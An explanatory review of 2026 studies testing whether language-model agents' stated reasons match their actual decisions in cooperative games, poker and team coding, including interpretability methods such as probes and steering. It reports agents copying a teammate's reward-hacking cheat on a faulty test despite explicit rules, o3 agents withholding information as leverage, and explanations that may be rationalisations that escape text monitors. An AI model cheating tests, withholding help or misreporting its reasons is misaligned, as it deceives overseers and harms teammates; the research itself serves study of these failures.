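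This reasoning is called superrationality. Philosophers disagree about whether it is sound, because the agent's choice does not cause the other player's. Under evidential decision theory, the agent should cooperate anyway, since its choice is evidence of what a similar player will do. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of the choice matter, so the agent should defect. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason in the causal way, and defected even at 100% similarity.

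Six of the nine models defected at 0% similarity and cooperated at 100%, with full cooperation starting between 60% and 80%. A model judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, checked their reasoning for 17 possible justifications. Superrational reasoning became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of responses. The models also regularly cited their own payoff but hardly ever joint welfare, presenting cooperation as the best way to earn points for themselves.

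If the models acted on this calculation, changing the payoffs should move the threshold in a predictable way. Kundu and colleagues gave each player 3 extra points whenever the other cooperated. Mutual cooperation then earned each player 5 points, which lowers the calculated threshold from 50% to 20%. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 did begin to cooperate at much lower scores. When the researchers instead multiplied every payoff by 3 or by 10, which leaves the threshold at 50%, behaviour stayed much the same. The stated reason correctly predicted both when behaviour would change and when it wouldn't, which is much better evidence that the models acted on it than how often they mention it.

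Other changes fit less well. An agent that is 30% different from another is presumably 70% similar to it, yet when the prompt described difference instead of similarity, Gemma cooperated only at 0% different. Kundu and colleagues also told the models that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which are no evidence of how another agent will choose. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still responded to the score. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored it, but at 100% similarity DeepSeek still cooperated in about 25% of cases and Gemma in about 67%.

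The calculation therefore seems to explain part of the behaviour, while the word "similar" has some effect of its own. Gemini followed broadly the same pattern when it had to answer without writing any reasoning, so similarity can affect its choice even when it doesn't write the calculation down. The written calculation may still describe a consideration that affects the choice.

### Mentioning a factor without acting on it

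Agents also discuss factors that have little effect on their decisions. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner. They varied the partner's reputation, its strategy and the facial expression it showed after each round. A cooperative partner, for example, looked regretful after exploiting the model.

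The partner's strategy had the largest effect on the three reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. They cooperated 91.2% of the time with a generous partner and 17.7% with an exploitative one. The partner's reputation had a smaller effect. The partner's facial expression had no overall effect, although the models' explanations showed that they had interpreted the faces correctly. It did have a small effect on Gemini, and it mattered more when the other signals conflicted.

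This doesn't make the explanations false. In one of them, Claude called its partner's regretful expression encouraging but defected, saying it had to punish the partner's defection anyway. A judge that only records whether a factor appears in the text would miss that Claude mentioned the expression but gave something else as the reason for its decision.

The last round provides another check, because there are no later rounds for cooperation to affect. In an earlier round, GPT-5.2 said it was cooperating to sustain a better long-run outcome. Consistent with that reason, it always defected in the last round with generous partners. Claude always cooperated with them in the last round, so its cooperation there can't have depended on the prospect of later rounds.

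De Melo and colleagues warn that the explanations could partly be rationalisations. In an earlier experiment with older models, they collected explanations in separate runs so that asking for them could not affect the main results. With the reasoning models, they asked for an explanation in every round.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

Agents in teams often give as a reason that the team has already accepted something. Vaid (2026) tested this reason in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, where agents decided whether to follow a teammate's example. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so any correct program would fail it. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code that singled out their inputs. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code and failing, or by stopping to report the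 problem. It could also cheat by making the faulty test pass, for instance with code that returned the wrong answer only for that test's input.

Agents in a team could open a file showing the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The software labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so cheats that passed were labelled accepted. Most of the experiments used the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna. Agents running it cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

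Agents that copied the code often cited its acceptance as a reason. One wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". If this was the real reason, changing whether the code was accepted, without changing the code itself, should change how many agents copy it.

Vaid therefore planted records containing the code of a real cheater from an earlier experiment and varied what the record said about it. Vaid fixed the sample sizes and predictions in advance, and most experiments used at least 84 agents per condition, enough to average out much of the variation between runs. In one of their experiments, by contrast, Yadav and colleagues hid three things at once: the other agents' revenues, public messages and each agent's own earlier thoughts. The o3 agents completed 22% more tasks, but the experiment can't show which of the three changes caused the increase.

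The odds of copying (the number of agents that copied divided by the number that didn't) were about 22 times as high when the record labelled the cheat accepted as when the cheat was labelled rejected, its acceptance was marked as withdrawn, or there was no label. In one comparison, Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, and copying fell from 96% to 68%.

Warnings also worked less well when a teammate's cheat was labeled as accepted. After an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents still cheated if the teammate's cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was labeled as accepted.

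Besides the word "accepted", a sentence in the team instructions also suggested permission by explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With the full record, 81 of 84 agents copied the cheat, compared with 74 without the "accepted" labels and 68 without the sentence. The sentence could also produce cheating by itself. Among lone agents that read it and saw no teammate's work, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. Working alone probably doesn't explain this gap, since lone agents in the first experiment cheated only 7% of the time.

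Vaid then examined Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, using a probe (a simple classifier that reads one piece of information from a model's activations). The probe detected whether the model had read a statement permitting it to cheat on the tests. Vaid scaled the scores so that working alone scored 0 and explicit permission scored 1. The average score was 0.49 when the model saw an accepted cheat and 0.35 when it saw the same cheat without labels.

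The difference is in the direction expected from the agents' stated reason, but it is small, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.36 to 0.61 and 0.22 to 0.47). Most of the rise above zero appeared even without a label. The probe may partly respond to the presence of cheating, or the model may treat a teammate's cheating as a sign that cheating is allowed. A probe also cannot show that the model used the information when it decided; showing that would require intervening on the activations.

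### Permission or a working method

Permission can't fully explain the cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer accepted or rejected each submission. It accepted only 1 of 172 cheats, so nearly all the agents that then saw a cheat also saw that the reviewer had rejected it. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents cheated.

Vaid suggests that the record may also have shown agents how to cheat. Every correct program failed the faulty test, and a teammate's rejected cheat was the only example an agent had of code that passed. Language models readily copy solutions they find in their input, and an agent might therefore copy the cheat.

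Results from three of Vaid's experiments with gpt-5.6-luna allow a rough comparison of the two explanations:

| | No statement about acceptance | Acceptance stated |
|---|---|---|
| **No cheat shown** | 4 of 68 cheated (6%) | 30 of 68 cheated (44%) |
| **Teammate's cheat shown** | 54 of 84 cheated (64%) | 81 of 84 cheated (96%) |

Stating that the team had accepted the approach raised cheating by 38 percentage points when agents saw no cheat and by 32 when they saw one. Showing agents the cheat raised cheating by 58 points without the statement and by 52 with it. Showing the cheat apparently had the larger effect, so an agent that cites only the team's acceptance has probably named a real cause but left out a larger one.

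The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments, and the agents in the top right cell worked alone. An agent that is shown a cheat also learns both a method and that a teammate was willing to break the rule. People often take what others do as a sign of what a group tolerates, and Vaid expected agents to do the same.

Some of Vaid's other results help separate the effect of seeing a cheat from the effect of who it came from. Agents copied a cheat in 84 of 84 cases when the record presented it as a teammate's work, and in 72 of 84 when it presented the same code as their own earlier attempt, so the source must have made some difference. But showing lone agents a working cheat with no source raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and attributing it to a teammate whose work the system had accepted had no further effect. A message from the cheater recommending its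 approach had no effect either.

Seeing honest work fail also led some agents to cheat, even without permission or a method to copy. Of the agents that saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none of those with an empty record.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) further supports the idea that agents pass on methods. In its experiments, cheats spread through code, shared memory, and plans that agents in one role wrote for agents in another. An agent can explain in a plan how to cheat without saying that anyone approved of it. But the way agents pass on a method seems to matter. When Vaid gave a new problem to agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first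 agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of what had influenced the first agent didn't reach the second through its notes.

The results may not carry over to other kinds of teamwork. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem that an honest agent could not pass. An agent probably gains less from a working example when honest work can succeed. Cheating also varied by problem. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on one problem spread to 30% of agents when nobody posted warnings, but on the next problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The probe results come from a much smaller model than gpt-5.6-luna, the model in the main experiments, so they are weak evidence of what gpt-5.6-luna was computing when it copied.

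Models also responded differently to the same record. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that how the models rank may depend on the setting, since the other study of cheating in coding teams found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Seeing a cheat accepted can cause one model to copy it but have no effect on another, so a reason that holds up under testing in one model still has to be tested in others.

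## Do agents act as their explanations say?

One way to check an agent's explanation is to compare what it wrote with what it then did. This requires the log of only one run, whereas planting a teammate's cheat and counting how many agents copy it takes hundreds of runs. If an agent writes that it is playing safe and then stakes most of its money, something in its explanation is wrong.

In *TriEx*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison at every decision in a series of Texas Hold'em poker games. Each player gets two private cards, and the dealer then turns up five shared cards in three stages, first three, then one, then another. Players bet before any shared cards appear and again after each stage. On their turn they can fold (give up the hand), call (match the current bet) or raise (increase the bet). Six language models, including GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, played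 against one another and against five simple programs with fixed styles of play.

### A record for every decision

Before each action, an agent wrote a sentence or two of explanation and filled in a fixed form. This is an invented example, for a hand with 100 chips in the pot and a cost of 20 chips to call:

| Field | Agent's entry |
|---|---|
| Explanation | "I probably have the better hand, and player 4 bluffs a lot." |
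| Hand strength | medium |
| Attitude to risk | conservative |
| Main goal | minimise loss |
| Evidence from opponent profiles | player 4, bluffing 0.70 |
| Intended action | large bet |
| Action | raise, 90 chips |

The 0.70 came from a profile the agent kept of player 4. Each profile scored five traits from 0 to 1, including aggressiveness, risk tolerance and bluffing frequency. After each hand, the agent saw statistics on how the opponent had played and proposed new scores, and the software changed each score by at most 0.05. The agent then received the profiles as part of the input for its next decision.

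The software stored the form with facts about the game, such as the cards, an estimate of the agent's chance of winning, and the pot odds. Pot odds are the cost of calling divided by the size of the pot after the call, here 20 ÷ 120, or about 0.17. Calling makes money on average if the chance of winning is higher than the pot odds.

A rule-based checker then searched the records for contradictions and missing entries. A model judge scored from 1 to 5 how well each explanation fitted the strength of the hand, the risk taken, the stated goal and the opponent profiles. For each of these four scores, it had to quote the words it based the score on or write "none". It also gave an overall score for faithfulness. The invented record would get at most 2 out of 5 on risk, because the judge's instructions set that limit when an agent calls itself conservative and raises by three quarters of the pot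 or more.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues called an explanation faithful if its claims agreed with the action and the facts of the game. They called it rationalised if it contained a contradiction or an implausible justification, or left out beliefs that mattered to the decision. They labelled borderline cases uncertain. Developers might want records of these labels to assign responsibility in a team or to let agents audit one another's claims, but both uses depend on what the labels measure.

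### Before and after the shared cards

The auditors found far more rationalised explanations once shared cards were on the table:

| Stage of the hand | Decisions | Rationalised (model judge) | Rationalised (rule-based checker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared cards | 1,533 | 31% | 15% |
| Three shared cards | 411 | 61% | 27% |
| Four shared cards | 291 | 64% | 33% |
| Five shared cards | 192 | 65% | 39% |

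Most of the increase in the judge's rate came with the first three cards, and the rate hardly changed after that. Wang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that explanations become less faithful as decisions become more complex.

The two auditors often disagreed about which models rationalised most. The checker gave Grok-3-Mini the lowest rate of rationalisation (14%), while the judge gave it the third highest (44%). The checker also classed all 278 high-risk actions as rationalised, compared with 11% of the rest. Some of the explanations for those actions were presumably accurate, so the checker seems to count a risky action as a fault in itself. The checker's rate rose over the course of a hand, partly because agents took more risks late on. Without the high-risk actions, it still rose from roughly 7% before the shared cards were dealt to 27% at the last stage.

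### Bad plays with honest explanations

A more serious problem is that neither auditor could observe how an agent reached its decision. The judge is instructed to assess how faithful the explanation is to the "real decision process", but sees only the game, the profiles, the explanation and the action.

Suppose an agent overrates a pair of nines, writes that its hand is strong, and raises for that reason. Its explanation is faithful, but if the software rates the hand as medium, the judge must give the explanation at most 2 for hand strength. The judge's instructions also suggest an overall score of 2 or less for any major contradiction, so the scores make an honest mistake look like a rationalisation. Conversely, an agent that raises out of habit can write a textbook justification and score 5.

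This could explain some of the jump after the first shared cards. Two private cards are fairly easy to rate, but once there are shared cards on the table, an agent has to work out which combinations it and its opponents might hold, so honest misjudgements probably become more common. How common depends on what the agents knew. *TriEx* states in its appendix that they received the software's estimate of their chance of winning, which should have prevented most such mistakes, but the prompt printed there lists only the pot odds.

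The same problem affects a result that seems to show the judges were poor. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared six model judges' faithfulness scores with scores from a stricter set of rules, which took account of pot odds and raise size. The correlations were only 0.29 to 0.39, where 1 means identical rankings of the decisions and 0 means unrelated ones. But the stricter rules scored the action and ignored the explanation, so they measured whether the play was sound. A perfect judge of faithfulness would give high scores to bad plays with honest explanations, so it would disagree with the rules about them.

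The judge agreed much more closely with the original checker, which did look at the agents' claims (0.78). But both penalise missing and contradictory claims, so they could agree with each other and still be wrong about how the agent decided. The researchers describe the rules as a reference point rather than a measure of whether explanations are correct, and they expected only moderate agreement.

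The judges could assess the opponent profiles more reliably, because these can be checked against the log. If an agent rates player 4 as the most aggressive opponent, anyone can count how often each player raised. In 95% to 99.9% of cases, the six judges correctly identified whether an agent had rated an opponent too high, too low or about right. Their estimates of the size of the errors were much less consistent, with correlations from 0.12 to 0.72. Even when a profile is accurate, the agent may not have used it to decide how to act.

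### Breaking a stated rule

Auditors can compare an agent's reasoning with its decision without judging whether the decision was good. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model argues for one action and takes another. For example, Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, reasoned that its three and ten were a weak hand and that it should fold, but then it raised. A model judge scored how well reasoning and action agreed on a scale from 0 to 2, using 20 pieces of reasoning per model. Average scores ranged from 1.53 for Qwen2.5-3B to 1.88 for OpenAI's o4-mini.

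In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Yufeng Wang (2026) splits this gap into two parts: whether an agent's stated decision follows from its reasoning, and whether the agent then carries out that decision. Agents almost always carried out the decision they stated. When they had to state it on a separate labelled line, their action differed from it in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

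The result depended heavily on the labelled line. When software instead searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise", it reported mismatches in 26% of cases for Haiku and 22% for Gemini. Most were false alarms, because an agent that weighs several actions mentions all of them and the software often picked the wrong one. Anyone who audits a team's free-text messages could make the same mistake.

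To examine the first step, Wang had agents write down their estimated chance of winning, the pot odds, a rule and their decision. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The rule required a raise, but Haiku called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Haiku broke the rule in 218 of 1,928 decisions (11%), and all but one of those 218 were more cautious than the rule required. DeepSeek-Reasoner broke the rule in only 3% of its decisions.

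Haiku clearly contradicted itself, whether or not raising was a good play, but it is less clear that its explanation was unfaithful. The prompt supplied the rule, so Haiku was repeating an instruction and not necessarily reporting how it had decided. Its remark about marginal strength may have been the true reason. In a follow-up experiment that supports this, Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and not comment on the quality of its hand, and the share of decisions that broke the rule fell from 13.9% to 6.8%. An auditor who looked only at the form would see a broken rule, but the free text next to it suggests why the agent broke it. Similarly, if a tester copies "block any patch without new tests" into its record and then approves such a patch as "a trivial change", the second entry may be its real reason.

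### Editing an agent's beliefs about others

*TriEx* also includes an intervention in which the researchers changed one number in an opponent profile, left the rest of the prompt alone and had the agent decide again. The edits were large, multiplying or dividing the odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), by about 12, so a trait at 0.50 went up to 0.92 or down to 0.08.

When agents' beliefs about an opponent's aggressiveness were edited, the agents chose a different action in 26% of cases, and 89% of the effects were in the expected direction. For beliefs about risk tolerance, the figures were 27% and 88%. Wang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that these beliefs influence what agents do.

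But agents often choose differently on a second run even when their profiles haven't changed. For aggressiveness, the researchers also reran the same decisions with unedited profiles, repeating each condition 50 times. Averaged over the six models, the action differed from the original in 25.3% of cases with an edited profile and 24.6% with an unedited one. Only Llama-4-Maverick showed a clear difference between the two, of about 3 percentage points.

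The researchers acknowledge that the two rates are similar and base their conclusion on the direction of the changes, arguing that random variation would not favour the expected direction. Their detailed results make this hard to accept. DeepSeek folded about 5 percentage points less often than in the original games whether the edit made an opponent look more or less aggressive. Qwen3-32B raised about 4 points more often in both cases. If the belief had caused these changes, opposite edits should have had opposite effects. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the agents used their profiles at all.

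Even a strong effect would have shown only that agents use their notes. A profile is text in the prompt and may differ from what the model represents internally about the same opponent. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) found such differences in three open-weight models. They trained probes to read hidden facts about a game, such as an opponent's secret card, from the models' activations. In four of five tasks, the probes were more accurate than the models' own answers to the same question. The models also responded more strongly to a belief written into the prompt than to one present only in their activations. An agent's notes can therefore affect its choices without being a good guide to what it has worked out about another player.

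### When helping is free

Poker leaves little room for cooperation, since every chip one player wins comes from another. In the information-sharing game that Yadav and colleagues designed, by contrast, agents are instructed to help each other and lose nothing by doing so. An agent only has to request the pieces of information it lacks, send those that others request and submit its finished tasks.

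The standard for perfect play is the score of a simple program. Each of the ten agents always has two tasks. An agent can request the missing pieces in one round and submit both tasks in the next, so 20 rounds allow ten cycles, or about 200 tasks for the whole group. The program averaged 204, slightly more because copies of the pieces spread among the agents, leaving them less to request.

A group of agents can fall short of this because they are unwilling to help or because they are unable to do the work. To separate the two, Yadav and colleagues had software take over one side of the exchange. When the software makes all the requests, the agents mainly have to decide whether to answer, so a low score suggests unwillingness. When the software answers all the requests, the agents have to ask for the right pieces and submit the tasks, so a low score suggests inability. This table gives the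 scores as percentages of perfect play, along with the share of each model's private thoughts that mentioned withholding information, using it as leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first:

| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Answers automated | Thoughts about withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 0.0% |
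| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% | 0.1% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% | 0.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 both did badly in the normal game. Gemini 2.5 Flash helped others readily but completed few tasks, even when it received everything it asked for. o3 was able to complete tasks, but its agents did not supply one another.

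Agents can do this much damage to a team's work while answering most requests. When requests were automated, the o3 agents still answered 62% of them. But each task requires four pieces, and if each request had an independent 62% chance of success, all four would arrive only about 15% of the time. This is a rough estimate, since agents can ask again.

The separation is less clean for o3-mini and GPT-5-mini, which scored much lower with requests automated than in the normal game. If automation had only reduced their work, they should have done at least as well. o3-mini answered 95% of requests in the normal game, so it did not seem unwilling to share. With requests automated, it answered 76% and submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had every piece. It may have handled the many automatic requests badly, or it may share more readily when it is asking for something itself. Either way,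 its 17.2% can't reflect willingness alone.

### What agents wrote when they withheld help

o3's thoughts often treated information as something to sell. One of them reads, "Q50 (value 100) will be a great bargaining chip." Words from trading and negotiation appeared 27 times per 1,000 words in o3's thoughts, 14 times in GPT-5-mini's and less than once in Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Gemini wrote instead about answering other agents' requests first "to build goodwill".

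Yadav and colleagues conclude that agents withheld information deliberately, not through misunderstanding. But o3 may have both acted deliberately and misunderstood, since it planned to withhold information even though doing so protected nothing.

The thoughts are also less direct evidence of how agents choose their actions. The reply format in the prompt puts the list of actions before the private thoughts, although Yadav and colleagues describe the thoughts as reasoning that agents produce before selecting their actions. A model that follows the format writes its actions first, so its thoughts are after-the-fact explanations for that round. They can influence later rounds, because each agent sees its earlier thoughts again. The researchers accept that some of the thoughts may be rationalisations, but argue that the patterns are too consistent across runs to be meaningless. But a model with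 a fixed habit of describing its choices would produce equally consistent patterns.

How often the models mentioned withholding also did not match their scores with requests automated. o3, GPT-5-mini and o3-mini all scored between 15% and 19%, but withholding was mentioned in 39.3% of o3's thoughts, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and 0.1% of o3-mini's. A monitor that searched for these phrases would therefore have caught o3 but missed o3-mini.

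The bonus for sharing offers a better test. If an agent holds information back because it wants something in return, paying it to share should increase its group's output, and the increase should be largest for the models that wrote most about withholding. The number of completed tasks did rise most for the three models that wrote most about it, by 191% for o3, 75% for GPT-5-mini and 47% for DeepSeek-R1. It rose by about 20% for GPT-4.1-mini and o3-mini and 10% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and barely changed or fell slightly for the two models that never wrote about withholding. Eight models are a small sample, and those that start low have more room to improve, although GPT-4.1-mini started lowest and gained little. Still, o3 responded to payment as its talk of bargaining would predict, which makes bargaining more believable as its reason for withholding. o3-mini wrote almost nothing about withholding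 and gained little from the bonus, so its poor score with automated requests probably had a different cause.

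## What inside a model drives its cooperation?

Paying o3 to share information made it share more, which is consistent with what it wrote about bargaining. But several different computations could produce the same response to payment. Researchers who can inspect a model's activations can look for the computation that produced a choice. Most of this research uses open-weight models, many of them small.

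### Reading and changing activations

At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of numbers, usually thousands of them. To train a probe, researchers record this list, *h*, in many runs and label each run, for example by whether the partner cooperated in the last round. They then fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that this score is high for one label and low for the other:

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

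Here *w* · *h* means multiplying each number in *h* by its weight and adding up the results.

A probe can find only what researchers have labelled. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that turns *h* into a much longer list, *z*, in which almost every entry is zero, and then rebuilds *h* from *z*. Each entry in *z* is a feature, and many features seem to match a recognisable concept. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, set out three steps for changing a feature during a run. With a common type of autoencoder, they are:

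1. Encode the activations as features: *z* = ReLU(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
2. Modify feature *i*: *z*′ = *z* + *αe*ᵢ, where *e*ᵢ is 1 for that feature and 0 for all others. A positive *α* strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it.
3. Decode the result: *h*′ = *W*₂*z*′ + *b*₂. The model then continues from *h*′ instead of *h*.

The autoencoder learns the values of *W* and *b* in training. Each feature has its own column in *W*₂, which is its direction *d*ᵢ, so adding *α* to the feature adds *αd*ᵢ to the decoded activations. Researchers can skip the encoding and compute *h*′ = *h* + *αd*ᵢ, a method called steering, which also avoids the autoencoder's errors in rebuilding *h*. They can steer with a probe too, using *w* as the direction.

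### Present, influential or the cause

A feature can be present in a model without affecting its decision, and strengthening a feature can change a decision it originally played no part in. To show that a feature caused a decision, researchers have to start from that decision, change only what the feature contributed, and see whether the decision changes.

Fan and colleagues' results illustrate the difference. Llama-3.3-70B played the ultimatum game, in which one player offers the other a share of 100 tokens. If the other rejects it, both get nothing. The model normally began to accept at about 30 tokens, but it accepted 10 when the prompt described it as altruistic. Its three most active features, which concerned economic trade-offs, cooperation versus competition, and the language of offers, were much the same in both cases. They described the game and can't explain why the model's choices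 changed. When the researchers strengthened an altruism feature, it became the most active one. Without this intervention it hadn't been among the top ten, so any effect it had when strengthened tells us little about what produced the model's ordinary choices.

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) found the same gap in the prisoner's dilemma. They trained probes on Llama-3-8B to tell whether the opponent had been cooperating or defecting, and the probes were 100% accurate at every layer. The task was easy because the opponent made the same move in every round of a history. They then switched off the five attention heads (parts of attention layers) that focused most on the opponent's past moves. This changed the probability of cooperating by only 0.04, whereas switching off all 32 heads in one layer changed it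 by 0.22. Other heads may have carried the information to the decision, but the probes' perfect accuracy couldn't show that any did, and Vaid's probe for permission to cheat has the same limit.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos could still control the choice. They set the activations along one direction, at one layer and one token, to a series of fixed values, and the probability of cooperating rose steadily from 0 to 0.925. But they picked those values themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how much the direction contributed to an ordinary decision. When they derived the direction again from new prompts, they got an almost unrelated one, and setting it to the highest value raised the probability of cooperating to no more than 0.51.

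Activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, comes closer to testing an actual cause because the model itself produced the new values. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation* (2026) describes a test with 100 pairs of board-game positions that differed in the placement of one piece and had different best moves. The model normally chose the other position's best move in 10 cases, but it did so in 66 when activations from that position were copied in at a late layer. When the activations came from an unrelated position, the model chose that position's move in only 12 cases, so the effect depended on what the activations represented. By contrast, steering along the direction that separated one player's turns from the other's never made the model move for the wrong player.

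Patching can also target individual features. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) does this in a game where one player decides how much to give another. Setting selected features to the values they had under a generous prompt changed how much the model gave under a selfish prompt.

### Steering agents in the prisoner's dilemma

In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, Chojnacki (2025) steered three small models (Gemma-2B, Gemma2-2B and Llama 3 8B). The prompt described two investment partners choosing between "project green" and "project blue". Each earned $5 if both chose green and $3 if both chose blue. If only one chose blue, that partner earned $7 and the other earned nothing, so green stood for cooperating and blue for defecting.

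Chojnacki gave the models all 64 possible histories of three rounds and recorded the probability of choosing blue in the fourth. For Gemma-2B, this meant testing 2,339 features, all those that were active somewhere in the prompt. Without steering, the Gemma models defected with a probability of about 55% and Llama with about 70%. These are some of the largest effects, averaged over the histories:

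| Feature | Model | Defection when adding the feature | Defection when subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Gemma-2B | 23% | 95% |
| Blue | Gemma-2B | 80% | 4% |
| Sacrifice | Gemma-2B | 22% | 69% |
| Environment | Gemma2-2B | 34% | 84% |
| Environment | Llama 3 8B | 42% | 95% |

The colour features served as a check that steering worked. They also show that steering can make an agent cooperate just by making the word "green" more likely, without giving the agent any motive.

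Some of the abstract features may work in the same way. The "environment" feature had a large effect in both model families, which surprised Chojnacki, but it may just favour the word "green", which people often use for environmentally friendly things. Swapping the meanings of the two colours would test this. If the feature then increased defection, it would have nothing to do with cooperation. The "sacrifice" feature is also hard to interpret, because it responds to several themes, including hope, victims and opposition to violence. A feature for "trust", which seems more relevant to the game, changed the probability of defection by only 3 percentage points.

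Chojnacki's preferred feature, in Llama, responds to mentions of good and bad faith. Steering with it lowered defection by about 23 points compared with no steering. The 28-point reduction reported in the abstract is the difference between the defection rates when steering in one direction (47%) and the other (75%). According to the main text, adding the feature made the model more cooperative, but according to the results table, subtracting it did.

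Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found more evidence that wording affects cooperation. Three larger models, asked to choose without reasoning, cooperated in 89% to 100% of rounds when the options were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", even after the researchers rescaled the payoffs. The rates fell to between 36% and 52% when the options were called "Circle" and "Square". A model that explained its cooperation only by the payoffs would leave out a large cause, the names of the options.

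An agent that acts from reciprocity should cooperate more after its partner cooperates than after its partner defects. Testing a claim of reciprocity therefore means measuring the gap between these two cases, which an average rate of cooperation doesn't show. Suppose steering raises cooperation from 60% to 80% after the partner cooperates, and from 30% to 50% after the partner defects. The agent has become more cooperative but no more reciprocal, because the gap is still 30 points. Chojnacki's 64 histories would allow this comparison, but averaging over them hides the gap.

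Chojnacki also had a larger model, Mixtral 8x7B, play against a partner that always cooperated. With the same prompt, Mixtral defected about 20% of the time in some games and about 80% in others. The partner's behaviour can't explain that difference, even if the model's explanations often cite it.

### Can we trust a feature's name?

Researchers usually have a language model read passages in which a feature is active and then name the feature. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, checked such names in Llama 3.1 8B. One feature labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin", apparently because both words begin with "coff". Two others had exactly the same label but behaved differently. A feature supposedly about climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

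Steering was unreliable too. When Ronge and colleagues strengthened a tennis feature slightly, the model named soccer instead of baseball as its favourite sport, and it mentioned tennis only after they doubled the strength. They chose their examples by hand, so we can't tell from them how common such failures are. Other features worked well, including one for coffee that responded to the word in several languages.

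A feature can also match its name closely and still be of little use for steering. Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, asked ten AI agents to find features for 20 concepts among 131,072 candidates in Gemma-2-9B. The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 on how well its chosen features distinguished texts about the concept from other texts, compared with 98.9 for features chosen by experts. On steering, the best agent scored 31.5 and the experts 57.8. The steering score counts only the increase in relevant output beyond what the model produced without steering or with a random direction of equal size, whichever was higher. Finding a feature that responds to reciprocity would therefore not be enough to show that the feature can steer cooperation.

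Probes have a similar problem because their labels can be ambiguous. Fan and colleagues trained their altruism probe by labeling accepted offers as high altruism and rejected offers as low. But a selfish player should also accept an offer of 10 tokens, since rejecting it earns nothing. Steering with this probe moved the lowest offer the model would accept to between 30 and 60 tokens. We would expect this if the probe's direction represented accepting offers, whatever the motive.

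The best response to these problems is to treat a feature's name as a guess and test what the feature does in the relevant setting. A "reciprocity" feature should respond to a partner's cooperation across different wordings, not just to the word "reciprocity".

### Features of the text and features of the agent

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents playing Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and sometimes betray each other. The researchers trained Qwen3-235B by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns a higher score more likely. They then fed game transcripts to another model, Gemma 3, and recorded its internal features. These features show how Gemma represents the text, so they can't show what Qwen computed when it offered an alliance.

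The features can still suggest causes to test. They showed changes during training in formal alliance proposals, ultimatums and role-play as an emperor, and showed that the agent had begun to send duplicate messages. Training gave a small reward for each message, so an agent that repeated an offer of alliance "to build trust" might really have done so because training had rewarded sending messages. The agent also began to write duplicate diary entries, which brought no reward, so the habit had spread beyond the behaviour that the reward encouraged.

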